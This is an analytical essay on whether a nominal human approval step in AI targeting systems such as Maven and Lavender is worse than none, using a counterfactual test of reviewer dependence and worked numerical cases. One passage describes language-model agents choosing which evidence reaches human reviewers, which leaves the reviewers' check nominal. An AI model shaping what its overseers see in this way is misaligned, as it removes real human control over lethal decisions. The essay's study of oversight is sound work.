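# Whether a nominal human check on AI targeting is worse than no human check

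## The human approval step in AI targeting, and when it is nominal

AI targeting is the use of artificial intelligence to find, rank or recommend people and objects for armed attack. Armed forces that use it usually say that a person approves each strike. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told a Senate committee in the spring of 2026 that "humans make decisions". Critics argue that this approval can become a formality, and that a formality is worse than no check. They say it stops few errors and makes other people less careful because they believe someone is checking. They also say that it hides the machine's mistakes, gives the strike legal and moral cover, and leaves a junior officer with the blame. Defenders reply that even a hurried look stops some gross mistakes and keeps a named person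 answerable. The dispute is hard to judge without knowing what the approval step consists of, what purposes it serves, and how to tell a formality from a check.

### From sensor to strike

The Maven Smart System is a well-documented targeting platform that Palantir builds for the US Department of Defense. Hvylya's *Palantir's Maven system plans Iraq-scale operations with a fraction of the staff*, relaying an investigation by The Economist, gives a scenario for how the software might find a mobile missile launcher in Iran. A resident mentions on Telegram that a launcher has just passed the house. Maven matches the message with satellite data on emissions from military radios and generates a target.

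The message is one of many inputs. US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. If a drone or satellite has the spot in view, computer-vision models pick out the vehicle and draw a yellow box around it on the operator's screen. The software has now nominated the vehicle as a target, and an analyst reviews the label. The software then ranks the aircraft or other units that could make the strike, and the operator can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. In Iran, Maven also generated courses of action for the strike unit, including attack vectors and munitions, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The operator picks a weapon, orders the strike and watches the result through the same sensors.

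By the time a person sees the launcher, software has already determined which data to combine and what to call the result. People confirm the label, choose the weapon and give the order, and an official who says that a human approved the strike may mean any of these steps. Rozouvan, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, reports for the defence publisher Janes that elements of the platform can run with only one human act, in which an operator approves the target and the system links the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targets on a phone or tablet.

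Speed is the reason for building such systems. CSIS reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, ten times what was possible before. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but that isn't how long anyone looked at each target, since many people work in parallel and planners may have picked many targets beforehand. In an army exercise series, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff, but the smaller cell has fewer people to look at each target.

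A launcher is also easy to identify because it looks like a weapon. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* describes a harder case in a fictional strike that draws on technology already in use. Algorithms that scan satellite images flag twelve sites of unusual activity in a month, including a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go, but the images don't show what the trucks carry.

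### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Maven is an AI decision-support system, software that finds, ranks or recommends targets while a person formally decides. Lavender, the Israeli system that +972 magazine described during the war in Gaza, is another. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), from the UN expert group on such weapons, characterises them similarly and adds that a system still counts as one even if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. Israel's Harpy NG, for example, can fly over an area for up to nine hours in search of enemy radars, according to Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*. A person decides that it should hunt radars there, but not which radar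 it will hit or when.

Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes that some autonomous weapons do not use artificial intelligence, and Amoroso and Tamburrini remark that even landmines arguably fit the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* points out that an ordinary fire-and-forget missile, by contrast, carries out a choice that a person has already made.

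Decision support systems and autonomous weapons are harder to tell apart than their definitions suggest. Klaudia Klonowska, whose talk the Asser Institute summarises in *Decision support systems and human machine interaction*, separates them by whether the software can connect data processing with the use of force, even if a person stands in between. By her test, the setup Rozouvan describes, in which one approval, tapped on a screen, closes the circuit to the weapon, is an autonomous weapon. Under the UN group's wording it probably is not, so long as the approval counts as human intervention.

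Diplomats have spent more than a decade on autonomous weapons. A review conference in Geneva in November 2026 agreed to two more years of work but did not open negotiations on binding rules, Anews reports. Dorsey and Bo (2025) observe in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that decision support has had comparatively little attention. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini want to extend to decision support the demand for meaningful human control, meaning that people have enough information, time and power over an attack to answer for it. They want this because, they argue, decision support formally preserves human authority while time pressure, cognitive limits and opaque software leave people with a marginal role.

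### Approving and vetoing

A person who must approve a strike is in a different position from one who may only veto it. Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt a five-step scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. The table gives a shortened version, with an added last column showing what happens if the person does nothing.

| Level | Machine's part | Person's part | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
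| 1 | None in the choice of target | Selects the target and starts the attack | No attack |
| 2 | Suggests alternative targets | Chooses which to attack | No attack |
| 3 | Selects a target | Must approve it | No attack |
| 4 | Selects and engages | May override and abort | Attack goes ahead |
| 5 | Selects and engages on preset mission goals | None after activation | Attack goes ahead |

At level 3 an attack waits for human approval, so a distracted approver delays it. At level 4 it goes ahead unless a supervisor vetoes it, so a distracted supervisor lets it through. The approver at level 3 can also check whether the targeted person has surrendered or is lying wounded. Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept a bare veto only for defensive systems that shoot at objects, such as those that intercept incoming shells. Their default is levels 1 and 2, and states would have to agree on every exception,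 including level 3. In this scheme, the approval step that armed forces offer as reassurance is a reduced form of control that needs its own justification.

US doctrine may be moving down the scale. The Pentagon revised its targeting principles in April 2026 without public disclosure, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. The new text describes humans as initiating actions in current practice, but it envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which resembles level 4. It also warns against relying on AI output without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible. The separate US directive on autonomous weapons still refers to "appropriate levels of human judgment".

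### The law of war and automation bias

The law of war binds attackers however they identified a target. Under the duty of distinction, they must tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and direct attacks only at what is military. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Attackers must also take feasible precautions, doing what is practically possible to spare civilians, including verifying the target and calling off the attack if the facts turn out to be different. For the approval step, a target is valid if an attacker who knew the facts could strike it without breaching any of these duties. ICRC's *Artificial intelligence in military decision making* (2024) concludes that, for decisions the law assigns to people, software outputs may inform human judgement but must not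 replace it. Lyngaas reports that the law makes commanders responsible but sets no explicit limit on where AI may operate in the sequence from detection to strike. The law also does not specify what an approval must involve.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even against other evidence. The Conversation's *Human oversight of AI systems may not be as effective* traces the idea to a 2006 paper in which the engineer Mary Cummings summarised how people come to trust computer systems too much. It also cites Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn, who argued in 1992 that people who work with computers can feel less accountable for the consequences and may even attribute agency to the computer. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that the bias grows stronger when a person's only role is to override choices the machine has already made. A nominal check, though,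 is a feature of the review arrangement rather than of the reviewer. An unbiased reviewer can have a nominal role for lack of time, and a biased one may still stop a blatant mistake.

### What the check is for

Amoroso and Tamburrini derive three roles for human control from the ethics and law of war: "fail-safe actor", "accountability attractor" and "moral agency enactor".

As a fail-safe actor, the person's role is to prevent a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians directly or causing excessive damage around the target. The case for this role rests on the claim that machines err differently from people, so a person could catch some of a machine's mistakes even if the machine made fewer overall. In adversarial tests, in which researchers deliberately try to fool a system, image-recognition software mistook school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, which few people would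 do. The argument applies only when the person is, in Amoroso and Tamburrini's phrase, "substantively involved" in the decision, not when they merely sign off on it.

As an "accountability attractor", the person who approves a strike is supposed to make it possible to punish someone if the strike is a crime. International criminal law requires intent or knowledge. If the machine chose the target, a commander can plead that nobody could have foreseen the choice, and programmers and manufacturers can say they played only a limited part. Amoroso and Tamburrini do not think state compensation would close this gap, because criminal law exists to condemn individuals for what they did. But the person who approves the strike may also lack the required knowledge. Madeleine Elish would describe that person as standing in a "moral crumple zone", absorbing blame for a system they barely controlled.

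The role of moral agency enactor comes from an argument about dignity. The philosopher Robert Sparrow holds that even in war people must acknowledge the enemy's personhood, and that when a machine launches an attack, nobody has decided whether the victim should live or die. Susanne Burri disagrees, comparing the machine to a lion, which does not disrespect the prey it hunts. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that deciding to take a life involves more than verifying that the target is legitimate. If Burri is right, the approval step serves only to catch errors and preserve accountability. Even if Sparrow is right, someone who presses a button without considering the victim may not have made the kind of decision he requires.

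Amoroso and Tamburrini want all three functions fulfilled "jointly and invariably", and call control perfunctory when it falls short of this. Defenders of a cursory look claim only that it partly fulfils the fail-safe function and mostly fulfils the accountability function. One of the main disputes is whether a human check can fulfil one function more fully than another.

### A counterfactual test

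A nominal check is a required human approval whose outcome hardly depends on whether the proposed target is valid. For example, a reviewer may approve a target because trucks are thought to be bringing rockets to a community centre. However formal the procedure, the approval was nominal if the reviewer would also have given it had the trucks been bringing food.

Over many targets, the test compares *p*, the share of valid targets that a reviewer approves, with *q*, the share of invalid targets that the reviewer approves. The difference *d* = *p* − *q* measures how much the reviewer's answer depends on whether the target is valid. Suppose a machine nominates 1,000 targets, 900 of them valid. One reviewer approves 891 of the valid targets and 96 of the 100 invalid ones, so *p* is 0.99, *q* is 0.96 and *d* is 0.03. This reviewer's check is close to nominal. Another reviewer approves the same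 891 valid targets but only 20 of the invalid ones, so *d* is 0.79.

The catch rate, 1 − *q*, is the share of wrong nominations that the reviewer stops, and it can mislead on its own. A reviewer who decides by tossing a coin has a catch rate of 50 per cent and a *d* of zero. The coin halves the number of valid and invalid strikes alike, and a commander could get the same result by attacking half as often.

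Johannes Himmelreich, whom Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss, says that a commander controls an outcome if there is an order that would bring it about and without which it would not happen, in all relevantly similar situations. A reviewer who approves everything can easily meet that condition, since without the approval there would be no strike. An official who insists that a human had the final say has therefore established only that the human had power over the strike, not that the decision depended on the target.

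*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) treats the human as something the program consults, and defines a "real query" as a consultation at which different answers can lead to different sets of outputs. The power to halt does not count, so the paper classes a plain choice between proceeding and stopping as "trivial monitoring" even when the reviewer is excellent, though it grants that stopping a machine can be a crucial safety role. This classification covers only what a system does with an answer. For an approval to be more than nominal, the system's output must depend on the answer and the answer must depend on the target. If a refusal only sends the file to other officers until somebody agrees, the approval is nominal even if the reviewer judges well.

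### What a real check needs

A reviewer's answer can depend on the target only if the reviewer has information, time, competence and the authority to refuse. The reviewer needs more information than the machine's recommendation. Amoroso and Tamburrini ask that operators be able to understand how the system processed its data and why it proposes a given target. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) adds that personnel should see which model and version, what data and which rules shaped the output.

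Fast targeting reduces the time available for human review. Critics told a hearing in Washington in September 2026 that AI targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). More information does not help a reviewer who cannot absorb it, and *Human-controllable AI* (2025) warns that overly complex or demanding interfaces weaken human judgement.

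Competence includes knowing where the system tends to fail, which Amoroso and Tamburrini would make part of military training. Authority to refuse means that the reviewer's refusal stops the strike and that the reviewer can refuse without being penalized. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* proposes that staff be able to reject an output without breaking the workflow, and that doubtful cases go automatically to a higher level. The EU's AI Act, which does not cover military systems, puts several of these conditions into law for systems that identify people by their biometric features. The Conversation notes that at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match.

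Chiodo and colleagues cite a similar list from Sterz and colleagues, who hold that effective oversight requires adequate understanding, self-control, the power to intervene and intentions that fit the purpose of the oversight. A reviewer who wants as many strikes as possible may meet the first three conditions and still approve everything.

These conditions vary by degree, and so does *d*. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* describes agency as shared between people and machines along a spectrum and across many networked systems. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) notes that time pressure and complexity may make oversight "more formal than meaningful", and pressure varies from day to day. The same officer may check properly in a quiet week and approve targets with little scrutiny on the first night of a war. No value of *d* marks the point at which a check becomes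 nominal, but the word fits when *d* is close to zero for the errors that matter. If a reviewer stops one wrong nomination in ten, debating that rate is more useful than debating whether to call the check nominal.

### Four hard cases

If a machine nominates ten thousand targets, all valid, a careful reviewer and a rubber stamp will both approve every one. Their records will be identical, and *q* cannot be calculated for either, because it is a rate over invalid targets and there were none. The only way to tell them apart is to slip in nominations known to be wrong, such as a food depot. If the reviewer refuses them, the check is real but has not yet been needed. A very high approval rate therefore does not prove that a check is nominal unless one also knows how often the machine is wrong. In practice nobody knows in advance that a machine is always right, and a long run of good nominations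 is likely to lead a reviewer to stop looking.

A human check can be real for some kinds of error and nominal for others. Suppose a reviewer checks only whether the building on the screen stands at the coordinates in the file. If 8 of every 100 wrong nominations have wrong coordinates and the reviewer catches all 8, the check is real for those errors. It is nominal for the other 92, such as a community centre at the right coordinates that was wrongly nominated as a rocket store, and comparing coordinates more carefully would not catch them. The value of the check therefore depends on which mistakes the machine makes, and calling it real or nominal is incomplete without naming the kind of error.

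Even an attentive reviewer's approval can be nominal when the software selects the evidence. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) discusses agents built on large language models that decide which data to surface and which sensors to trust. Davidovic compares such an agent to a police officer who gives a prosecutor the facts that point to guilt and leaves out a video that supports the alibi. The prosecutor charges the suspect in good faith, but Davidovic holds that the officer drove the outcome. The test of a human check is whether the reviewer would have refused if the trucks had really carried flour, with the software still building the file. An attentive reviewer would refuse if the file showed sacks of flour. But if the software would still have shown trucks, night-time arrivals and a suspicious phone nearby, the reviewer would still have approved, and the check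 is nominal.

Commanders have always decided on evidence their staff selected, and this does not make every commander a rubber stamp. That limits Davidovic's argument but does not defeat it. A commander can ask an intelligence officer what he left out, or send someone to look again. A reviewer who can open the raw drone video around the yellow box has some of that power, but one who receives only a finished summary has almost none. Whether approval is nominal therefore depends on whether the reviewer can check the facts independently, and whether that check could reveal the error.

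The last reviewer can see the target clearly, but refusing a strike brings a reprimand, a lost promotion or a transfer. She recognises that the community centre is feeding families and approves the strike anyway. Her answer does not depend on her judgement of the target, so the check is nominal. Chiodo and colleagues list insufficient power as a workflow failure and lack of courage as a human one, but here the workflow produces the lack of courage. The penalties rarely silence her completely. She may still refuse to approve a strike on a hospital full of patients, but the heavier the penalty, the larger the error must be before she objects. The test puts her in the same class as the reviewer with the curated file, but their legal positions are far apart, because liability under international criminal law depends on intent or knowledge and she knew the centre was feeding families.

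## What "worse than no check" compares

Anyone who calls a nominal check worse than no check is comparing two arrangements, but critics usually describe only the first, in which an officer approves a target without really looking at it. They seldom say what would have happened to that target if no officer had been involved in the decision. The machine might have struck it anyway. The armed force might have bought a more cautious machine, or used the one it had only for a few easy kinds of target. Or its staff might have picked targets without AI.

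### The argument in six premises

With every step in place, the critics' argument has six premises:

1. A nominal check stops few wrong strikes.
2. It makes other people less careful.
3. It hides the machine's errors.
4. It gives strikes legal and moral cover.
5. It puts the blame for wrong strikes on the wrong person.
6. Without it, stricter safeguards or a narrower use of AI would follow.

The conclusion is that a nominal check is worse than none.

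Premise 1 implies only that the check does little good. Removing a smoke alarm that detects one fire in twenty makes a house safer only if the family has been leaving candles burning because they trust the alarm. Premise 2 is the claim that the human check has this kind of effect.

Hidden errors, cover and misplaced blame are harms too, but they do not by themselves cause extra deaths. Suppose a strike hits a community centre that was feeding families, and a minister defends it by pointing to the officer who approved it. Without the officer, the minister might have blamed the enemy for hiding among civilians, and the system would still have nominated targets the next morning. In that case the cover changed only the minister's defence. Cover causes extra deaths only if somebody who could have stopped or restricted the system let it run because a human was approving the strikes, which is premise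 6.

Critics usually leave this step unstated. *Humanwashing* quotes Ben Green, who has written on human oversight of government algorithms, as arguing that oversight policies "create a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms". This comes close to stating it, since a loophole matters only if there is a rule that would otherwise apply. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026), a paper on AI in organisations generally, is more typical. It describes "fictional human oversight", which preserves the appearance of human control while weakening actual control, and recommends explicit tests of whether reviewers have the power to change outcomes. That recommendation does not depend on whether organisations would behave better if they could not claim human oversight.

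The conclusion does not need premise 6 in one case. If analysts forward more bad nominations because they expect an officer to catch them, and the officer catches fewer than the extra ones they forward, then the check leads to more deaths even if no law, contract or policy would have changed without it.

### Three meanings of "no check"

The simplest baseline is the same system at the same volume with the approval step removed. The reviewer from the earlier example sees 1,000 nominations, 100 of them wrong, and approves 96 of the wrong ones. Without her there would be 100 wrong strikes instead of 96, so she is better than no check. But if the analysts upstream would weed out five or more of the wrong nominations themselves, knowing that nobody would check their work, removing her would mean fewer wrong strikes. A reviewer who sees only the machine's file probably makes no difference when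 the machine errs because its data is outdated. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, reports that this was the likely cause when a US strike killed more than 150 people at a school in Minab, Iran.

Another baseline is the system that a force would field if nobody could claim human approval. Here the number of nominations and the machine's error rate may both change. Write *N* for the number of nominations, *e* for the share of them that are wrong and *c* for the reviewer's catch rate, and mark the alternative system's values with a prime. The nominal check then leads to more wrong strikes than the alternative when

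*N* × *e* × (1 − *c*) > *N*′ × *e*′.

If a check catches 4 per cent of wrong nominations, removing it reduces wrong strikes only if wrong nominations fall by more than 4 per cent. The closer a check is to a formality, the smaller the fall needed. If a force with 100 wrong nominations halved them because it could no longer point to an approving officer, it would make 50 wrong strikes instead of 96.

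Removing the check could also increase the number of wrong strikes, because a person who approves each strike slows the system down even if she never refuses. If removing her let the force strike 2,000 targets instead of 1,000, with the same share of errors, there would be 200 wrong strikes instead of 100. Premise 6 amounts to a prediction that the force would become more cautious without the approval, but it might only become faster.

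The last baseline is no AI targeting at all. Suppose staff working without AI strike 300 targets in the same period, and 60 of them are wrong. That is fewer than the 96 wrong strikes by the machine and its reviewer, but it is a fifth of the staff's strikes, against about a tenth of the machine's. The staff also hit 651 fewer valid targets, which a commander would count as a heavy loss. None of the six premises includes the numbers for this comparison, which depends on how often each method errs and how many strikes each makes possible.

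A critic can also hold that AI targeting with nominal human approval is worse than no AI targeting, without believing that removing the approval would end AI targeting. Davidovic (2026), for example, argues that some agents built on large language models leave human judgement with no real effect, and that armed forces cannot justify using these agents to fuse data or manage battles in lethal operations. But she rejects a ban as unrealistic.

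### What "worse" can measure

The usual measure is wrongful deaths, but critics also care about whether anyone learns of the machine's errors and whether the right people answer for them. A reviewer can prevent some deaths and still make the errors harder to find. Suppose she stops four wrong strikes, and investigators who look into the other 96 find her approval on each file and blame her for the mistakes. Nobody notices that the machine keeps mistaking food deliveries for rocket deliveries. Without her there would have been four more wrong strikes, but the investigators would have had only the machine to examine. If they then halved its error rate, the next thousand nominations would bring 50 wrong strikes, compared with 96 if she kept stopping four and the machine went uncorrected. That reduction requires somebody to act on the investigators' findings, so the argument from hidden errors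 to deaths also relies on premise 6.

Accountability is harder to compare because people disagree about who would be responsible for a strike if there were no check. If it would be the commander who switched the system on, a nominal check is worse because it lets a junior officer take the blame instead. If it would be nobody, one can argue that holding even a junior officer with little control responsible is better than holding no one responsible, though someone concerned about fairness to that officer may disagree.

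Dan Summers, in an October 2026 article for War on the Rocks, adds a measure that these three leave out. He explains that in British targeting doctrine a legal adviser answers whether a force could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser answers whether it should. His example is a commander responsible for scores of coalition deaths, whom intelligence has located in a compound near a site of great cultural significance. The strike would be lawful, but the man is in talks with a faction exploring a ceasefire through a back channel, and killing him would almost certainly end those talks. A reviewer who asks only whether the target is valid would approve the strike, and a catch rate would not count that as an error. On Summers's account, a check can therefore be nominal on the political question even when it is real on the legal one.

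The table shows which premises bear on each comparison.

| "No check" means | Wrongful deaths | Knowledge of errors | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same system, same volume, approval removed | 1 (few strikes stopped), 2 (less care) | 3 (hidden errors) | 4 (cover), 5 (wrong person blamed) |
| System fielded if nobody could claim human approval | 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 (stricter safeguards follow) | 3 and 6 | 4, 5 and 6 |
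| No AI targeting | 1 and 2, plus each method's error rate and number of strikes | 3, plus how visible staff errors are | 4 and 5, plus who answers for staff errors |

Legal and moral cover bears on deaths only in the middle row, where the link depends on a prediction about how the force will behave. Someone who compares the same system with and without the approval has to argue that the approval makes other people less careful in order to show that it leads to more deaths.

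### A button wired to nothing

Suppose an engineer installs an approval button but never connects it. The machine nominates a target, the officer presses "approve" or "refuse", and the missile launches at the same moment either way. The button can affect who dies only through what people believe about it.

An analyst who believes the button works may send on a doubtful file because the officer will look at it. An investigator who believes the same may record a wrong strike as a human misjudgement. A prosecutor may charge the officer with a killing she could not have prevented, and a parliament may fund a system it would have refused if it had known about the missing wire. If everybody knew about the wire, none of this would happen, and the button would merely be useless.

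Believing that the button works can also do good. The analyst may prepare the file more carefully because an officer will read it. The officer may believe that she is responsible for each strike and complain to her superiors when the machine nominates a clinic. The thought experiment therefore shows that any harm from a useless check must come from people's belief in it, but doesn't prove that such a check does harm.

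An ordinary nominal check works a few times in a hundred. Its total effect is the wrong strikes it stops plus whatever people do because they believe it works. To conclude that it is worse than the same system without an approval step, critics must show that this belief does harm and that the harm outweighs the benefit of the strikes stopped.

On this view, rather than remove the check, an armed force could keep the officer and correct the belief about what the check does. It could tell analysts, courts and parliament that a person glances at each target and stops about four errors in a hundred. It would still stop those four strikes but lose most of the cover the check provides. If the force could do this, an honestly described nominal check would be better than no check, and the critics' objection would be to the false description.

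Honesty might not last, for two reasons. "A human approves every strike" is literally true of a nominal check, so an official can keep repeating it without lying. And an officer who hears every day that her approval is a formality may stop looking altogether, which would lose the four strikes as well. To counter claims like the official's, *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) advises readers who meet the phrase "human in the loop" to ask what effect the human has on the decision and what evidence there is for that effect. The title, modelled on "greenwashing", refers to language that mentions a human in order to put a system in the best light.

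### Would stricter safeguards follow?

Some evidence for premise 6 comes from rules that apply only when no human takes part. Villar (2026) reports in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* that Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, refused in February 2026 to let its models power fully autonomous weapons. Villar objects that such a line seems to treat a human's mere presence as the central safeguard and so lends an illusion of legitimacy. Summers notes that Maven ran Claude during the war with Iran. Without the approval step, Anthropic's rule might have barred that use. But the Pentagon could have looked for another supplier, so the case shows that an approval can keep a particular product in service, which is less than premise 6 claims.

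A case from outside targeting is clearer. A contributor to The Cipher Brief, a site for national security commentary, describes how Microsoft maintained US government cloud systems with the help of engineers in China. The Pentagon restricts foreign nationals' access to sensitive systems, so Microsoft hired "digital escorts" in the United States to enter the engineers' code changes for them. Many escorts did not understand the changes. Without this formality, using the engineers this way would have broken the restrictions, and Microsoft would have had to use a narrower arrangement.

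Wilson and colleagues point out that some safeguards in EU data protection law similarly cover only decisions based "solely on automated processing", so a company can escape them by adding a person to the process.

In US weapons policy, much less depends on the approval. Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* explains that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a human decision for every use of force. The Pentagon's revised targeting principles already refer to future systems that people would only monitor. A US commander who dropped the approval step would face political resistance and perhaps restrictions in a supplier's contract, but no general ban. Premise 6 is therefore plausible where a particular rule depends on a person's presence, but weak where the main obstacle to full autonomy is embarrassment. Embarrassment may still matter a good deal in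 a democracy, but critics would have to show that it would lead to stricter safeguards rather than just new wording.

### Who claims that it is worse than none

The contributor to The Cipher Brief comes closest to the full claim, arguing that when review turns into rubber-stamping, a force gets "the worst of both options": the delay of human review without the safety. Delay is not among the six premises, and it harms the force that waits. The argument is strongest in cyber defence, where the contributor cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of how long attackers take to exploit a software flaw after its disclosure. The average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. If patches must wait for human review, a defender may lose to an attacker whose software acts without it.

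The argument applies poorly to a strike on a building that will still be there in an hour. It also weakens as the rubber stamp gets faster, because a quicker approval causes less delay. The contributor also concedes that a quick sanity check can catch obvious errors and calls this "genuinely valuable", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the check brings delay and no safety. The piece gives commanders a choice between making the review genuine, by slowing the system or narrowing its scope, and admitting that the system is effectively autonomous and building controls to match. It does not recommend simply dropping the officer.

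Davidovic (2022), in *What’s Wrong with Wanting a “Human in the Loop”?*, worries about "pretend human control", which gives the appearance of safety and oversight without the substance. She argues that weapons sometimes work better without a person, as with ship defences that must react faster than anyone can, or large groups of drones that keep changing their behaviour as they share information. She also doubts that a person's approval of each target has moral value of its own. Suppose a soldier either identifies a man in enemy uniform approaching a base with a rocket launcher, or gives a base-defence system that description and lets it find whoever fits. If the data are equally good, Davidovic sees no moral difference between the two. On her view, the reason to keep a person is that the system works better with one, so she sees no moral reason to insist on one where the system works as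 well without.

This is a conditional case for dropping the human, and a nominal check may not meet the condition. A reviewer who approves nearly everything rarely overrules the machine when it is right, so she does little to make it less accurate. Wilson and colleagues cite a survey of more than a hundred studies of decision systems, which found that combining people with AI reduced performance where the AI outperformed the people. A reviewer who never changes the machine's output cannot cause such a loss. If a reviewer stops four wrong strikes in a hundred and delays nothing that matters, she should stay by Davidovic's own test. Davidovic objects to the pretence because it leads people to neglect better solutions, including not using AI at all for some purposes, such as killer robots that rely on facial recognition. This resembles premise 6 but is more cautious, because she does not predict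 that armed forces would adopt those solutions if the pretence ended.

In his Modern War Institute article, Michael Santoro calls last-minute human overrides the least trustworthy way to fix an algorithm's errors in combat. He imagines a force that knows only that a threat involves a white van. An operator who sees a white van must weigh the chance of missing an attack against the chance of killing civilians. Santoro thinks commanders should settle that balance when they design the system, instead of leaving it to a tired person with seconds to decide. He would keep operators to watch for patterns that suggest the whole system is failing. His alternative to the nominal check therefore still includes people, and he claims only that approval of individual strikes should not be the main safeguard.

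Summers claims even less. He accepts that no armed force can keep its present form of oversight and also get the full military benefit of AI targeting, and concludes that governments should redesign oversight, not abandon it. He suggests using AI to help reviewers by finding relevant precedents, flagging allies' sensitivities and, more ambitiously, acting as a red team that challenges each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds before a commander decides. He warns of risks, including a "triage trap", in which software filters the options before a commander sees them. He also insists that investigators must be able to reconstruct how a system reached its recommendation, as a review did with the analysts behind a mistaken US strike in Kabul in 2021. Whether his red team would help depends on its sources of information. Software that tests a recommendation against the same records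 that produced it could be used to question the reasoning, but not to discover that the records were out of date.

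## Which errors a cursory check can catch

Premise 1 of the critics' argument, that a nominal check stops few wrong strikes, depends on what share of the machine's mistakes are gross errors. A gross error is a wrong nomination that a brief look at the available evidence is enough to reveal. An officer who spends seconds on each target will stop a good share of the mistakes if many are gross, but almost none if few are, however hard she concentrates.

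### The case for a quick look

If the number of nominations stays fixed, a reviewer who can only reject targets cannot add a wrong strike. She may reject some valid targets, but she can only help the civilians whom the machine picked by mistake. She can help them without being a better judge than the machine, as long as she errs on different cases.

A quick look can also stop many errors at once when they have a single cause. An Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press that the military's targeting system had mistaken a list of high school students for potential fighters (Biesecker, Mednick and Burke, 2025, *AP exposes Big Tech AI systems' direct role in warfare*). The only incriminating evidence in several people's files was a spreadsheet titled "finals" in Arabic, which held at least 1,000 names from an exam list. The officer noticed the mistake, as almost anyone who read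 Arabic could have done in a minute. He worried about colleagues, some of them under 20, who were under pressure to find targets quickly.

This is the strongest kind of example a defender of cursory checks can offer, since one person's glance may have protected hundreds. But the officer could notice the error only because he had the spreadsheet in front of him, and he would have missed it if he had seen just a name and a high score.

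### What Lavender did

Abraham (2024), in *'Lavender'*, described a targeting process in which officers saw much less. His report for +972 magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and worked with AI-generated targets. By their account, Lavender analyses surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rates almost every one of them from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

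The developers give the software records of a few confirmed militants, and it scores everyone else by their statistical likeness to them. Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist interviewed in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), calls this method positive-unlabelled learning. Officers then choose a threshold, and anyone who scores above it becomes a potential target. At its peak the list held 37,000 people, according to a senior officer whom Abraham calls B., but the number rose and fell with the threshold.

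About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's selections and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the machine had picked someone. For alleged junior militants, the only remaining check on the person was whether the target was a man. Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women in their military wings, so a woman's voice on the phone meant the machine had probably made a mistake. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and did dozens a day. If he heard a man, the strike was permitted, subject to an examination of the expected harm to civilians. Tracking software then alerted officers when the man came home, and the air force bombed the house, usually at night.

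At 20 seconds each, one person could check 37,000 targets in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. At half an hour each, the checks would have taken 18,500 hours, or about 23 shifts for each of a hundred officers. That is a lot of work in the first weeks of a war, but possible. One of Abraham's sources defended the short checks on other grounds, saying that a junior militant was not worth an officer's time and that the army accepted the resulting mistakes.

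The 10 per cent error rate is less reliable than it seems. With a sample of 300, the true rate would probably be between about 7 and 13 per cent, but only for the threshold in force when staff took the sample. B. said that they attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough targets, and that at times the machine began to include police officers and civil defence workers. Staff also checked the sample for affiliation with Hamas, a looser test than whether an attacker may lawfully kill the person. One source who had worked with the data science team said the training data included civil defence workers labelled "Hamas operative". A reviewer who applied the same label would have counted such a person as a correct result.

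### What a voice could reveal

If a Hamas operative gives his phone to his wife and the machine marks her as a target, the officer hears a woman and rejects the target. If he gives the phone to his son instead, the officer hears a man and approves, and the air force bombs the son's house. The machine makes the same mistake in both cases, but the check catches it only when the phone's new owner is female.

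According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes were phones that had been passed to a son, an older brother or some other man. He may have heard mainly about mistakes that the check had missed, so his remark does not give a catch rate. But a voice would also seldom expose the other errors that Abraham's sources list, which include men with the same name and nickname as an operative, militants' male relatives, and policemen whose pattern of calls resembled a fighter's. One source said that Lavender also marked some minors. A boy's voice might have given him away, but targets did not have to be over 17, so no rule required an officer who heard a boy to refuse. Judged by whether approval depended on the target's validity, the check was real for women and close to nominal for men.

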